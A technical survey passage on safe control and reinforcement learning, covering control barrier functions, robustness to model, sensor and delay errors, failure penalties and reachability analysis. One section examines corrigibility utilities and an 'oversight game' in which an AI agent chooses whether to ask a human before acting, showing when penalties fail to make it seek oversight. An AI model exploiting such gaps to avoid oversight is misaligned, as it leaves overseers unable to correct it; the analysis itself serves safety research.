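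A *backup policy* keeps the constraint hard. The designer starts with a small set of states within which a simple controller can certainly keep the system, such as a car standing still in front of the wall. The filter then simulates the backup policy from the current state for a fixed time T. A state counts as safe if the simulated trajectory avoids failure throughout and ends in the small set. Such a state always has an allowed action, since the agent can switch to the backup policy.

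The resulting safe set is usually smaller than the viability kernel. If the backup is full braking at 5 m/s² and T is one second, the set excludes every speed above 5 m/s, even on an empty road, because the car couldn't stop within that second. A longer T admits higher speeds but requires more computation at every step.

*Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Cosner, Singletary and colleagues, 2021) used this method on a Segway, a two-wheeled vehicle that has to balance. It can't simply brake, because its wheels first have to roll further forward to tip its body back. The backup controller returned it to an upright position, with T set to one second. This method is a good fix for machines that can reliably stop or hold still, and it doesn't require the designer to compute the whole kernel.

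### A wrong model

Suppose the designer assumes the brakes can slow the car at 5 m/s², but they are worn and deliver only 4 m/s². At 10 metres per second and 10 metres from the wall, the formula gives h = 0, so full braking should be just enough. But the car needs 12.5 metres to stop, so it hits the wall at about 4.5 metres per second.

The same error can be harmless if the filter acts early. Suppose the car starts 15 metres from the wall at the same speed, with a policy that keeps requesting +1. With α = 1, the filter never requires more than about 3.9 m/s² of braking, which the worn brakes can provide, so the car stays safe. With α = 4, the filter begins to brake later and soon requires more than 4 m/s², so the car hits the wall at about 3.6 m/s.

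A *robust* barrier allows for the error in advance. Let ε be the most by which unmodelled effects can lower h per second. The filter enforces

L_f h + L_g h·u − ε ≥ −αh,

so the original condition holds for any error within the bound. The agent pays for this margin even when the model is accurate. A filter that allows for brakes of 4 m/s² makes a car with good brakes leave 12.5 metres to stop where 10 would do. The stricter condition also leaves fewer allowed actions, which makes conflicts between barriers more likely. *Feasibility of multiple robust control barrier functions for bounding box constraints* (2025) studies when robust barriers that together confine a system to a box can all hold.

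*Input-to-state safety* is a weaker guarantee that leaves the filter as it is and limits how far the system can stray. If errors lower the rate of change of h by at most ε, then ḣ ≥ −αh − ε, and the exponential argument from the previous section gives

h(t) ≥ −ε/α + (h(0) + ε/α)·e^(−αt).

If a system starts in the safe set, h never falls below −ε/α. With ε = 0.5 metres per second and α = 1 per second, h can fall at most half a metre below zero, and the designer can subtract this margin from h beforehand. The same bound on h holds when a slack variable relaxes the barrier condition by no more than ε.

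The car with worn brakes crashed with α = 4 but not with α = 1, even though the formula seems to favour a large α. The formula assumes that the actuators are strong enough to do whatever the filter requires, even outside the safe set, and the worn brakes were too weak for that.

Both repairs need a reliable value of ε, which is hard to get when the model is learned from data. He, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions for Model-Free Control under Constraints*, point out that errors in a learned model and a learned barrier compound. They learn which actions are safe in which states, so their filter needs no model while it runs. If the learning error has a known bound, they can adjust the constraints so that a safe action always exists. Their reinforcement learning version has no such bound, so it has no guarantee.

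The dynamics may also change during operation, for example when an actuator fails or a battery wears out. Ohnishi, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Barrier-Certified Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Applications to Brushbot Navigation*, accept that some violations are then inevitable. Their method keeps relearning the model and guarantees, under certain conditions, that the agent returns to the safe set. This guarantee is not enough if a single violation would be a disaster, because it only covers recovery.

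### Measurement error and delay

A filter that relies on sensors keeps the estimated state safe, but the true state may differ. Cosner and colleagues drove a Segway at 1 metre per second towards a line two metres from its reference point and used a camera to estimate its position. With an ordinary barrier filter, the estimated position stayed on the safe side, but the Segway crossed the line after 6.7 seconds.

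They then used a *measurement-robust* barrier function, which enforces

L_f h(x̂) + L_g h(x̂)·u − (a + b‖u‖) ≥ −αh(x̂),

where x̂ is the estimated state and a and b are proportional to the largest possible error. The term b‖u‖ appears because an error in the state also makes the effect of the action uncertain. With an error bound of 0.4 metres, the Segway stayed behind the line. The filter ran 250 times a second, fast enough for a balancing vehicle.

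The guarantee depends on the bounds being correct. Cosner and colleagues measured the position error with a motion-capture system. They estimated some of the other constants by sampling simulated states and taking the steepest slope they found, a method that could miss a steeper one elsewhere. For learned vision systems, *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2020) relates the worst-case error to how densely the training data cover the possible states.

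Larger estimation errors make such filters hard to design. *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (Rober, Jia and How, 2026) compares two families. Some filters evaluate the condition at the estimated state and add a margin, but tend to allow collisions as the error grows. Others look for an action that is safe in every state the robot might be in. In front of an obstacle, this can leave the robot unable to choose a direction, because turning left suits some of its possible positions and turning right suits others.

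Their compromise assumes the worst case for the part of the condition that the action does not affect, and uses the estimated state for the rest. They also trained a neural network to replace the worst-case calculation with a smaller margin. The table gives results from 1,000 simulated quadrotor flights past an obstacle, at the larger of the two error levels they report.

| Filter | Unsafe flights | Flights that ran out of time | Computing time per step |
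|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.9% | 0% | 0.01 ms |
| Ordinary barrier | 17.7% | 0% | 0.47 ms |
| Three filters with a margin at the estimate | 3.8% to 15.7% | 0% | 0.51 to 0.59 ms |
| One action for all possible states | 0% | 2.0% | 45.28 ms |
| Worst-case compromise | 0% | 0% | 2.27 ms |
| Learned margin | 0% | 0% | 0.57 ms |

The learned margin has no formal guarantee, and 1,000 flights without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 0.3 per cent. The worst-case compromise has a certificate that a computer can check after choosing each action, but the check may fail. The team also ran ten trials per filter on a robot dog. The robot underestimated its travel by up to 18 per cent, and the team added an artificial 15-centimetre error in its sideways position. It collided in three of the trials that used the ordinary barrier and in none that used the learned margin. Ten trials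 are few, but the recorded paths show that the position errors caused the collisions.

Delay has a similar effect, because the state changes before the filter's action takes effect. Suppose an obstacle appears 12 metres ahead of a car coasting at 10 m/s. Braking at 5 m/s² would stop the car in 10 metres, but if the brakes take 0.3 seconds to respond, only 9 metres remain and the car hits the obstacle at about 3.2 m/s. If the designer knows the delay, the filter can predict the state when the brakes will respond and apply the barrier condition there, but the prediction has to be accurate. *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* (2026) studies such systems and combines limits on the state and on the action in one quadratic program.

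### Between two samples

A computer can enforce the continuous-time condition only at the moments when it picks an action. Suppose the car is again 15 metres from the wall at 10 metres per second, with perfect brakes, α = 4 and a requested acceleration of +1. The condition allows accelerations of up to +5, so the filter passes the request on. If the computer holds this action for half a second, the car will be 9.9 metres from the wall at 10.5 metres per second and need 11 metres to stop. It can no longer avoid the crash, even though the filter applied the formula correctly.

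One repair is the discrete-time condition from the previous section. With a half-second step and the same α, the highest allowed acceleration is about −0.6 m/s² instead of +5, so the car has to start braking gently at once. This assumes that the model correctly predicts the car's state at the end of the step.

The discrete-time condition doesn't cover the time between samples, so another repair adds a margin for it. Cosner and colleagues needed one because their filter checks the simulated backup trajectory only at fixed intervals. Every point on the trajectory is within half an interval of a check, so the margin is half the interval times the state's maximum speed times the steepest slope of h. Halving the interval halves the margin, so a fast computer can keep it small. Cosner and colleagues also mention earlier work on sampled systems that uses interval arithmetic, which calculates with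 ranges of values instead of single numbers.

### Noise of unlimited size

If random disturbances have a maximum size, a robust barrier can allow for the worst of them. Many models instead use Brownian motion, in which a disturbance of any size is possible, though large ones are rare. *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2020) claimed that, in this case, the system stays in the safe set forever with probability one if the average rate of change of h, including the effect of the noise, is always at least −h.

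*Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (Clark and Fan, 2023) refutes the claim that the barrier condition keeps a stochastic system safe with probability one. In its simple counterexample, a point moves purely at random along a line, the safe set is the numbers from zero up, and h equals the position. The average rate of change of h is zero, which is at least −h everywhere in the safe set, so the condition holds. Yet the point eventually becomes negative with probability one. If it starts one metre from the boundary and the variance of its position grows by one square metre per second, it has about a 32 per cent chance of leaving the safe set within a second and a 92 per cent chance within 100 seconds.

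The flawed proof divided time at the moments when h crosses a chosen level and argued from each interval to the next. But Brownian motion can cross a level infinitely often in an arbitrarily short time, so the crossing times can accumulate at a single moment, and the argument cannot continue beyond it. Five later papers used the false result, according to So and colleagues.

They prove that reciprocal barriers, which go to infinity at the boundary, do keep the system safe with probability one. From this they derive a corrected condition for h:

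μ − σ²/h ≥ −h²·α₃(h),

where μ is the average rate of change of h, σ is the strength of the noise in h, and α₃ is an increasing function that is zero at zero. Near the boundary the right-hand side vanishes, so μ must be at least about σ²/h. If σ² is one square metre per second, the agent has to push h up at about 10 metres per second when h is 10 centimetres, and at 1,000 metres per second when it is a millimetre. *Safety-Critical Control of Stochastic Systems using Stochastic Control Barrier Functions* (2021) likewise notes that the actions need to be unbounded at the boundary. Even an unbounded push may be too weak. If it grows only in proportion to 1/√h while the noise stays constant, So and colleagues show that the system can still reach the boundary.

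Real actuators have limited force, so if the safe set is bounded and the noise acts in every direction, the agent eventually leaves the set with probability one. Designers can still bound the probability of leaving within a given time. *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems With Quantitative Evaluation of Probability* (Nishimura and Hoshino, 2022) proposes a barrier function for estimating the probability of staying in the set. Such an estimate means little without its time span, because a risk of one in a million per step, at ten steps a second, adds up to about 3.5 per cent an hour.

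### Safe but stuck

The theorem allows an agent to stand still forever. Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada give an example in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria*. A point can move in any direction in the plane and should reach the origin without entering a circle of radius 1.5 centred three units above it. The controller tries to reduce V = ½(6x₁² + x₂²), where x₁ is the horizontal and x₂ the vertical distance from the origin. The barrier is a hard constraint, but a slack variable lets the controller relax the requirement to reduce V.

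A point that starts above the circle can get stuck at its top. To get around the circle, the point has to move sideways. This raises the horizontal part of V faster than the small descent along the circle lowers the vertical part, so the controller pushes the point back to the top. If V weighted both directions equally, a small sideways nudge would free it.

Their fix rotates V as the point approaches the obstacle, so that the goal and the barrier never pull in exactly opposite directions. They prove that this removes all resting points on the boundary if the action can push the system in every direction and the barrier function is convex, as for a round obstacle. In their simulations, every trajectory reached the origin. *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs* (2021) locates the resting points for a more general class of systems and proposes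 another modified quadratic program.

*Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Mestres, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies filters added to a controller that would otherwise reach its goal from any starting point. It finds that the filter creates unwanted resting points only on the boundary of the safe set, and that their positions do not depend on the choice of h or α, so tuning the barrier does not remove them. For a single bounded obstacle in the plane, the number of these points is odd under the paper's assumptions, so there is at least one. If there is exactly one, it is a saddle point, which traps only trajectories that approach along a particular line. If there are three, one is stable and attracts all nearby trajectories.

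In the plane, a large enough α rules out trajectories that circle forever. But Mestres and colleagues constructed a three-dimensional system that circles endlessly on the surface of a spherical obstacle whatever h and α are. They also found that every linear system with fewer independent actions than state variables has a safe set in which some trajectories move away without limit under every controller. An engineer who wants the agent to reach its goal therefore has to check the policy, the filter and the shape of the safe set together.

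## What infinite and finite costs can guarantee

A safety filter works with any policy, but the designer must first find a barrier function. An infinite cost requires specifying only the failure set, and it works if the dynamics are deterministic and the optimisation is exact. If every policy has some risk of failure, they all have infinite expected cost, so the designer has to rank them another way or use a finite cost.

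### How an infinite cost spreads backwards

For example, a cart moves along a sloping track with positions 0 to 5, where position 0 is the bottom of a cliff and counts as failure. At positions 4 and 5, the cart can either hold its place at a cost of 1 per step or roll down one position at zero cost. Positions 1 to 3 are doomed because they are icy, and the cart slides down one position per step whatever it does. Positions 4 and 5 form the viability kernel.

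*Dynamic programming* finds the lowest total cost V from each position with the Bellman equation,

V(x) = min over u of [c(x, u) + γ·V(x′)],

where c is the cost of the current step, γ is the discount factor (here 0.9) and x′ is the next position. The calculation starts with V = ∞ at position 0 and V = 0 elsewhere, then updates all positions in repeated sweeps.

| Sweep | Position 5 | Position 4 | Position 3 | Position 2 | Position 1 |
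|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | ∞ |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | ∞ | ∞ |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |
| 5 | 0.9 | 1.9 | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |
| Limit | 9 | 10 | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |

Discounting leaves the infinite cost unchanged, so each sweep spreads it back one position until it reaches position 4, where the cart can either roll or hold. Rolling now has infinite cost but holding has finite cost, so the minimum is finite and the infinite cost spreads no further.

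The best plan from position 5 is to roll to position 4 and hold there forever, which has a cost of 9 instead of 10. The cart therefore stays right next to the ice. An infinite cost on failure provides no safety margin, because being close to a doomed state adds no cost to a viable one. A designer who wants a margin has to enlarge the failure set or add another cost.

### When every policy has some risk

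Now suppose that at each step, a gust of wind has a one-in-a-billion chance of pushing a holding cart down one position. Holding at position 4 then has infinite expected cost, because a billionth of infinity is still infinite. The expected cost from position 5 is also infinite, because gusts can push the cart to position 4 and then onto the ice. Every action now has the same infinite expected cost, so expected cost can't distinguish holding from rolling straight onto the ice, or a policy with a one-in-a-billion risk of failure from one that fails half the time.

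*A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (2012) deals with this problem in planning, where an agent has to reach a goal at the lowest expected cost. A *dead end* is a state from which the agent can no longer reach the goal. If no policy is certain to avoid dead ends, every policy may have infinite expected cost. One remedy in the paper is to let the agent give up for a finite penalty D, which it does as soon as the expected cost of reaching the goal is D or more. Policies then have finite costs that the agent can compare, but the agent also abandons goals that it could reach at an expected cost of D or more.

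Moral philosophers have a parallel debate about absolute prohibitions. In *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006), Frank Jackson and Michael Smith consider a ban on killing innocent people that holds however many lives the killing would save. In their example, a skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to stop him is to shoot him. If he means to kill them, the ban doesn't apply, but he may be innocent. If any chance of innocence rules out the shot, the ban becomes extremely demanding, because people are almost never certain of someone's guilt.

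An absolutist could instead allow the shot when the chance of innocence is below some threshold, such as 5 per cent. But suppose there are two such skiers, each threatening a different group and each with a 4 per cent chance of being innocent. Each shot is permissible on its own, but shooting both is forbidden, because the chance that at least one skier is innocent is 7.8 per cent if the chances are independent. Jackson and Smith take this kind of result as a serious objection to absolutism.

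Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch replied in *Deontology, Individualism, and Uncertainty* (2008) that such constraints protect each person separately, so pooling the chances for different people is a mistake. Michael Huemer is more pessimistic. In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (2010), he argues that theories which give some reasons infinitely more weight than others risk becoming irrelevant to decisions, absurdly demanding or paradoxical in the way the two skiers illustrate.

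The individualist reply is plausible for rights, but it is little help to a machine's designer, who wants to know whether the machine will ever crash. That depends on the total risk over the machine's lifetime. A risk threshold for each action can't limit this total, because the machine may take any number of actions whose individual risks fall below the threshold.

### Ranking goals by priority

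Under *lexical priority*, an agent compares options on the most important criterion first and uses the next one only to break ties. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* proposes such a rule for infinite penalties. The agent finds the policies with the highest probability of reaching the goal, then picks the one among them with the lowest average cost over successful runs.

This rule does distinguish a risk of one in a billion from one in two. But it ranks a policy with a risk of 0.999 in a billion above one with a risk of one in a billion, even if the safer policy's cost is a million times as high. In a random environment, two policies seldom have exactly the same risk, so the lower-priority criteria rarely affect the choice.

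Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, applies the idea of lexical priority to *corrigibility*, an agent's willingness to let humans correct it or switch it off. In the basic version, an assistant makes one decision. It can act at once, wait for a human to approve or stop the action, or shut itself down. Five utilities score what it does, in order of priority:

1. deferring to the human,
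2. keeping the off switch usable,
3. telling the truth,
4. avoiding large or irreversible effects,
5. doing the task.

The paper calls the combination lexicographic, but mathematically it is an ordinary sum, α₁U₁ + … + α₅U₅, with finite weights. Normally a large enough gain on a low-priority item could outweigh a loss on a high-priority one. Nayebi prevents this by limiting how large each utility can be and requiring gaps between the weights. For example, if the task utility is never larger than B in either direction, one condition is

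α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + B·α₅.

The deference utility is +1 if the assistant waits and −1 otherwise, so it loses 2α₁ by not waiting. Under this condition, that loss is more than it could gain from the third, fourth and fifth utilities combined. Nayebi proves that every optimal policy then waits for the human, keeps the switch usable, tells the truth and avoids lasting effects.

The weights can be finite only because a violation has a minimum size. If B is 10 and every impact violation has a size of at least 0.1 before weighting, the fourth weight has to be more than 200 times the fifth. If violations can be as small as 0.001, the ratio has to be more than 20,000, and if they can be arbitrarily small, no finite ratio is enough.

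When the agent has to learn the five utilities from data, the guarantee becomes a limit on the probability of failure:

P(failure) ≤ (1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃)·(ε_plan + 4ε_model).

The Δs measure the margin by which the weights meet the conditions. The first error term is the utility lost through imperfect planning, and the second is the largest error in the learned total. For example, the weights could be 10,000, 5,000, 3,000, 2,000 and 1, with B = 10 and a minimum impact violation of 0.1. If planning is perfect and each learned utility is off by at most 0.0001, the formula limits the probability of failure to about 4.7 per cent. With errors of 0.001, the limit is 47 per cent. Multiplying all the weights by ten doesn't lower the limit, because the errors in the total grow by the same factor.

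The proposal therefore shows that finite weights can reproduce a strict ranking, but only for an agent that knows its utilities almost perfectly. If the agent learned its utilities from data, the errors would have to be very small for the limit to be useful.

### Infinite cost after a budget runs out

Some harms are acceptable in small amounts, such as wear on a motor or a few seconds in a restricted area. The standard model for these is the *constrained Markov decision process*, in which an agent maximises reward while keeping its expected total cost within a limit. Because the limit applies to the average, individual runs can far exceed it. For example, a policy can meet a limit of 10 with no cost in nine runs out of ten and a cost of 100 in the other.

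*Sauté RL* (2022), by Aivar Sootla, Alexander Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, applies the limit to each run instead. It adds one number to the state, z, which is the share of the safety budget that remains. Without discounting, z starts at 1 and changes by

z_(t+1) = z_t − ℓ(x_t, u_t)/d,

where ℓ is the safety cost of the current step and d is the total budget. The agent pays the normal task cost while z is zero or more, and an infinite cost once z is negative.

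The states where the budget is overspent therefore form another failure set, in a state space with one extra dimension. Dynamic programming propagates the infinite cost back to every state from which overspending is unavoidable, as it did for the ice. Since the policy takes z as an input, it can also act more cautiously as the budget shrinks. A policy with a finite expected cost stays within the budget with probability one.

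The method still can't rank policies if each has some probability of exceeding the budget, because their expected costs are all infinite. In practice, the learning algorithm replaces the infinite cost with a large finite number. Sootla and colleagues prove that the optimal values approach those of the infinite-cost problem as this number grows, but the proof doesn't establish that any particular number is large enough.

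### Logarithmic barriers

Instead of a cost that jumps to infinity at the boundary, a designer can use one that rises towards infinity as the agent approaches. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning with Time-Varying State and Control Constraints*, describe the usual form. If each limit has the form G_i(x) ≤ 0, the cost gains the term

−μ·Σ log(−G_i(x))

inside the limits and is infinite everywhere else. The positive constant μ sets how strongly the barrier counts against the task.

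For a car that must keep a positive gap d to a wall, the term is −μ·log d. With μ = 1 and d in metres, it is 0 at one metre, 2.3 at 10 centimetres, 6.9 at a millimetre and 13.8 at a micrometre. It rises so slowly that a reward of 14 is enough to justify stopping a micrometre from the wall, but no finite reward justifies touching the wall because the term goes to infinity as d goes to zero.

Unlike a plain infinite cost, the logarithm creates a margin. Suppose a slow vehicle is penalised 1 for each metre of its distance d from the wall. With the logarithm added, it minimises d − μ·log d, which is lowest at d = μ, so with μ = 0.5 it stops half a metre away. Because of this margin, the vehicle no longer does what is best for the original task. A smaller μ reduces this distortion but also the margin.

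The steep rise in cost near the boundary causes problems in training. Many algorithms use two neural networks, an *actor* that picks actions and a *critic* that estimates their future cost. These algorithms sample the cost only at separate time steps, so a car's barrier cost can jump from zero to infinity when it moves a metre between two steps. Zhang and colleagues note that such jumps can make the networks' weights diverge.

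Their remedy is a *relaxed* barrier, which follows the logarithm up to a small distance from the boundary and then continues as a smooth function that stays finite. If a quadratic curve takes over 10 centimetres from the wall and μ = 1, the cost is only 3.8 at the wall and about 74 a metre past it. Gradients remain manageable, but the constraint is now a penalty. To compensate, Zhang and colleagues build a repulsive force into the policy, which pushes the action away from the limits as the state approaches them.

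*Robust Learning-Based Predictive Control for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes a related method, which uses barriers in a controller that repeatedly plans a fixed number of steps ahead and carries out only the first. If a plan has a finite cost, all its states and actions are within their limits. Another barrier makes each plan end in a set where a known controller can keep the system, so a plan cannot end in a state from which breaking a limit is unavoidable. The paper nevertheless describes this as turning hard constraints into soft ones. The method's networks only approximate the best plan, so the safety proof uses limits tighter than the real ones to leave room for a bounded approximation error.

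### The finite penalty that is large enough

A finite cost is enough for the cart on the icy track. Suppose that falling off the cliff costs p and ends the run. If the cart rolls from position 4, it falls four steps later, so the discounted cost is 0.9⁴·p, or about 0.656p. Holding forever costs 10, so holding is the better choice whenever p is above about 15.2, and a penalty of a million leads to the same behaviour as a penalty of 16.

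Massiani and colleagues prove that a finite penalty for failure can be enough to keep a deterministic system safe. Their theorem assumes that rewards are bounded, that an optimal policy exists, and that once failure is unavoidable, it happens within some maximum time T_f under any policy. There is then a finite threshold p* such that, for any larger penalty, every optimal policy keeps the system in the viability kernel (the set of states from which failure can be avoided) if it starts there. These policies also earn the highest reward that any safe policy can earn.

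In discrete time, the threshold is

p* = [R_D·(1 − γ^(T_f+1))/(1 − γ) + (R_out − R_in)/γ − V_min]/γ^(T_f).

Here R_D is the highest reward per step outside the kernel. R_out is the highest reward for any action that doesn't lead to a viable state, and R_in is the lowest reward for one that does. V_min is the total reward that the best safe policy earns from the worst viable state.

The proof compares leaving the kernel with staying in it. An agent in a doomed state can collect at most R_D per step until it fails, and it then pays the penalty after at most T_f steps. Its total is therefore at most

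R_D·(1 − γ^(T_f+1))/(1 − γ) − p·γ^(T_f),

which falls without limit as p grows. A safe policy never pays the penalty, so V_min stays the same. Once p exceeds p*, even the most rewarding way out of the kernel is worse than the least rewarding way to stay inside, and no optimal policy leaves. Among policies that stay, the penalised total equals the original total, so the best of them is also the best for the task.

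In the cart example, costs are negative rewards, so R_D = R_out = 0, R_in = −1, V_min = −10 and T_f = 3. The formula gives 15.2, the same as the direct calculation. In general it gives a penalty that is sufficient but may be larger than necessary.

The threshold depends heavily on the discount factor and the time to failure. Suppose all rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the worst viable state has a value of 0. In the least favourable case, the agent earns 1 for every step outside the kernel and R_in is 0. The table shows the penalty that suffices in this case.

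| Longest time to failure | Discount factor 0.99 | Discount factor 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 13 | 23 |
| 50 steps | 68 | 2,150 |
| 100 steps | 177 | 418,000 |

The large numbers arise because discounting shrinks a penalty that comes many steps after the decision that caused the failure. With a discount factor of 0.9, a penalty 100 steps away counts for less than a thirty-thousandth of its nominal size. A car with a top speed of 30 metres per second and brakes that slow it by 5 m/s² will crash within six seconds of entering a doomed state, because even full braking can't delay the impact for longer. At ten steps a second and a discount factor of 0.99, a penalty of about 86 would be enough.

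Massiani and colleagues conclude that a designer should penalise the earliest sign of failure. In one of their examples, a robot drives on a shelf and may fall off. Its reward is -1 per unit of time until it reaches the far end, but +1 per unit of time while it falls. With the paper's standard settings, a penalty for hitting the ground has to exceed 4.4 if the fall takes one unit of time, and 295 if it takes five. A penalty of about 1 is enough if the designer applies it at the edge of the shelf.

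Making the robot more far-sighted also lowers the threshold, but only up to a point. A very far-sighted robot gives more weight to the losses it would accumulate on the shelf, so falling becomes more attractive again.

The penalty needed for failure also depends on the reward. The same paper simulates a satellite that must not crash or drift out of radio range and should reach a stable orbit. If the satellite earns a reward only at the target orbit, any positive penalty works. If it earns a reward whenever it is near the right height, the penalty has to be 111, because it can collect this reward while passing through at a speed from which it can't recover. If the reward is instead reduced for high speeds and thruster use, the penalty has to be 136, because some viable states then rank below states where failure is unavoidable.

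### Limits of the penalty theorem

The theorem is about optimal policies, and a trained policy is rarely optimal. With a penalty of 16, the cart's cost is 10.5 for rolling onto the ice and 10 for holding, so an agent that overestimates the cost of holding by 0.6 will roll. With a penalty of 1,000, the cost of rolling is 656, so it would take a much larger error to make the agent roll, although very large penalties can make training harder.

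A step in the proof also fails when a neural network estimates the values. In an exact calculation, a higher penalty lowers the values of states from which failure is unavoidable and leaves those of viable states unchanged. A network estimates both with the same weights, so the penalty can distort its estimates for viable states too. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether any finite penalty guarantees safety in this case.

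The assumption about the time to failure is also hard to satisfy. According to the paper, in continuous time it conflicts with Lipschitz dynamics, in which a small change in the state changes the motion by a proportionally small amount. In many such models, an unavoidable failure can take arbitrarily long to occur.

Take the unstable system ẋ = x + u, where the action u lies between −1 and 1 and failure means reaching 5 or −5. The viability kernel is the range from −1 to 1. If x starts at 1 + ε, just above 1, the agent's best action is u = −1, but the excess over 1 still grows as ε·e^t. Failure takes about 6 seconds from 1.01 and about 15 seconds from one millionth above 1. This time grows without limit as the starting point approaches 1, so discounting can shrink any fixed penalty to almost nothing for states just outside the kernel.

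Massiani and colleagues reply that this is often a flaw in the model. A standard model of walking predicts that some unavoidable falls take infinitely many steps. More detailed calculations suggest that any walker who can avoid falling can stop within two steps, and the paper reports that the same holds for real robots. This defence is reasonable for walking machines, but a designer who relies on it needs evidence of how long failures take in the actual system.

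According to the paper, the theorem should extend to bounded noise if the kernel contains only states from which the agent can stay safe under any such noise. If no such states exist, as in the windy version of the track, failure is always possible, and the designer has to decide how much risk to accept.

### Penalties when some risk is allowed

A limit of zero in a constrained Markov decision process is a hard constraint, and the penalty theorem covers it. Massiani and colleagues use a two-state system to show that a limit above zero is different. In the first state, the agent can stay, which earns nothing, or jump to the second, which earns 1 but counts as failure. The discount factor is 0.1, and the discounted risk of failure may be at most 0.01.

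The problem comes down to choosing θ, the probability of jumping. Both the expected reward and the discounted risk are 0.1·θ, so the best permissible choice is θ = 0.1. If a penalty p replaces the limit, the agent maximises

0.1·θ·(1 − 0.1·p).

The agent always jumps when p is below 10 and never jumps when p is above 10. When p is exactly 10, the expression is zero for every θ, so all policies tie, including the one that always jumps, which has ten times the permitted risk. The right policy is also optimal, but nothing leads a learning algorithm to choose it over the others.

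This doesn't contradict *strong duality*, a standard result for constrained Markov decision processes. Strong duality guarantees a penalty for which at least one optimal policy also solves the constrained problem, but it doesn't guarantee that the other optimal policies do. The solution usually has to choose between actions at random to reach exactly the permitted risk. A penalised agent has no reason to randomise unless the actions are equally good, and then every mixture is equally good too. When the permitted risk is zero, the problem becomes an ordinary Markov decision process inside the viability kernel, and randomising is unnecessary.

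A penalty can still enforce zero risk in a random environment if every unsafe policy carries enough risk. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) studies an AI agent that at each step either acts alone or asks, while a human either trusts it or oversees it. The human can correct an action only if the agent asks and the human oversees. Both receive the same reward, which falls by λ for each unsafe action and by the smaller amounts c_ask for asking and c_over for overseeing.

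Their theorem assumes that at least one safe policy exists and that every unsafe policy has a probability of at least η of ever taking an unsafe action. If

λ > (c_ask + c_over)/((1 − γ)·η),

every optimal policy is safe and uses as little oversight as a safe policy can. According to the proof, the most that a safe policy can lose is the cost of asking and overseeing at every step, (c_ask + c_over)/(1 − γ), while an unsafe policy loses at least λη.

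The required penalty grows without bound as η, the smallest chance of a violation under any unsafe policy, approaches zero. If asking and overseeing cost 0.1 each and the discount factor is 0.99, the penalty must exceed 40 when η is one in two, 20,000 when it is one in a thousand, and 20 billion when it is one in a billion.

The assumption is also hard to meet if policies can act at random. An agent that fails to ask at a dangerous step once in a billion times may have a violation probability of only one in a billion, and it could make this smaller still, so no positive η is a lower bound for all unsafe policies. With finitely many states and deterministic policies, there are only finitely many policies, so the smallest violation probability among the unsafe ones is positive.

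The proof by Overman and Bayati also counts each violation at its full penalty, although the agent's total discounts later ones, so its threshold for the penalty λ can be too low. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9 and only oversight at the first step can prevent a violation that is otherwise certain 100 steps later. With the same costs as before, the formula gives a threshold of 2. But the agent compares an immediate cost of 0.2 with a penalty discounted to 0.9¹⁰⁰·λ, so it asks for oversight only if λ is above about 7,500. If every unsafe policy has a probability of at least η of a violation within T steps, dividing the threshold by γ^T corrects the error.

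## Computing, learning and checking a barrier function

The barrier theorem and the safety filter both need a valid barrier function. For a car approaching a wall, a designer can derive one from the stopping distance. Most systems have no such formula, so engineers compute the function numerically or train a neural network to approximate it. Numerical methods can come close to the largest safe set, but only for systems with a handful of state variables. Neural networks can handle more variables, but engineers then have to check that the trained network is a barrier function.

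### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

*Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* calculates how close the system will come to failure from each state if it acts as well as possible. Let m(x) be the margin in state x, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, with negative values in the failure set. The value of a state is

V(x) = max over policies of the smallest m along the trajectory.

If V(x) is negative, even the best policy fails at some point, so x is failed or doomed. The states with V(x) ≥ 0 form the viability kernel.

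For the car, if m is the gap to the wall, the best policy is full braking, so the value is the gap minus the stopping distance. This is the same function used earlier as the car's barrier.

Where there is no formula, a computer starts with V = m and repeats the update

V(x) ← min{ m(x), max over u of V(x′) },

where x′ is the next state. Take the cart on the icy track again. It can hold its place at positions 4 and 5, slides down from positions 1 to 3, and fails at position 0. Let m be the position minus one, so that only the cliff has a negative margin.

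| Sweep | Position 5 | Position 4 | Position 3 | Position 2 | Position 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 and later | 4 | 3 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The negative values spread through the doomed states and stop at position 4, as the infinite cost did. Unlike the infinite cost, V also measures how much room a viable state has.

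In continuous time the update becomes a partial differential equation. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) describes the version with disturbances such as wind as a game in which the controller tries to stay away from the failure set and the disturbance pushes the system towards it. The solution gives the largest set that is safe against the worst disturbance. The complement of this set contains the failed and doomed states and is called the *backward reachable tube*.

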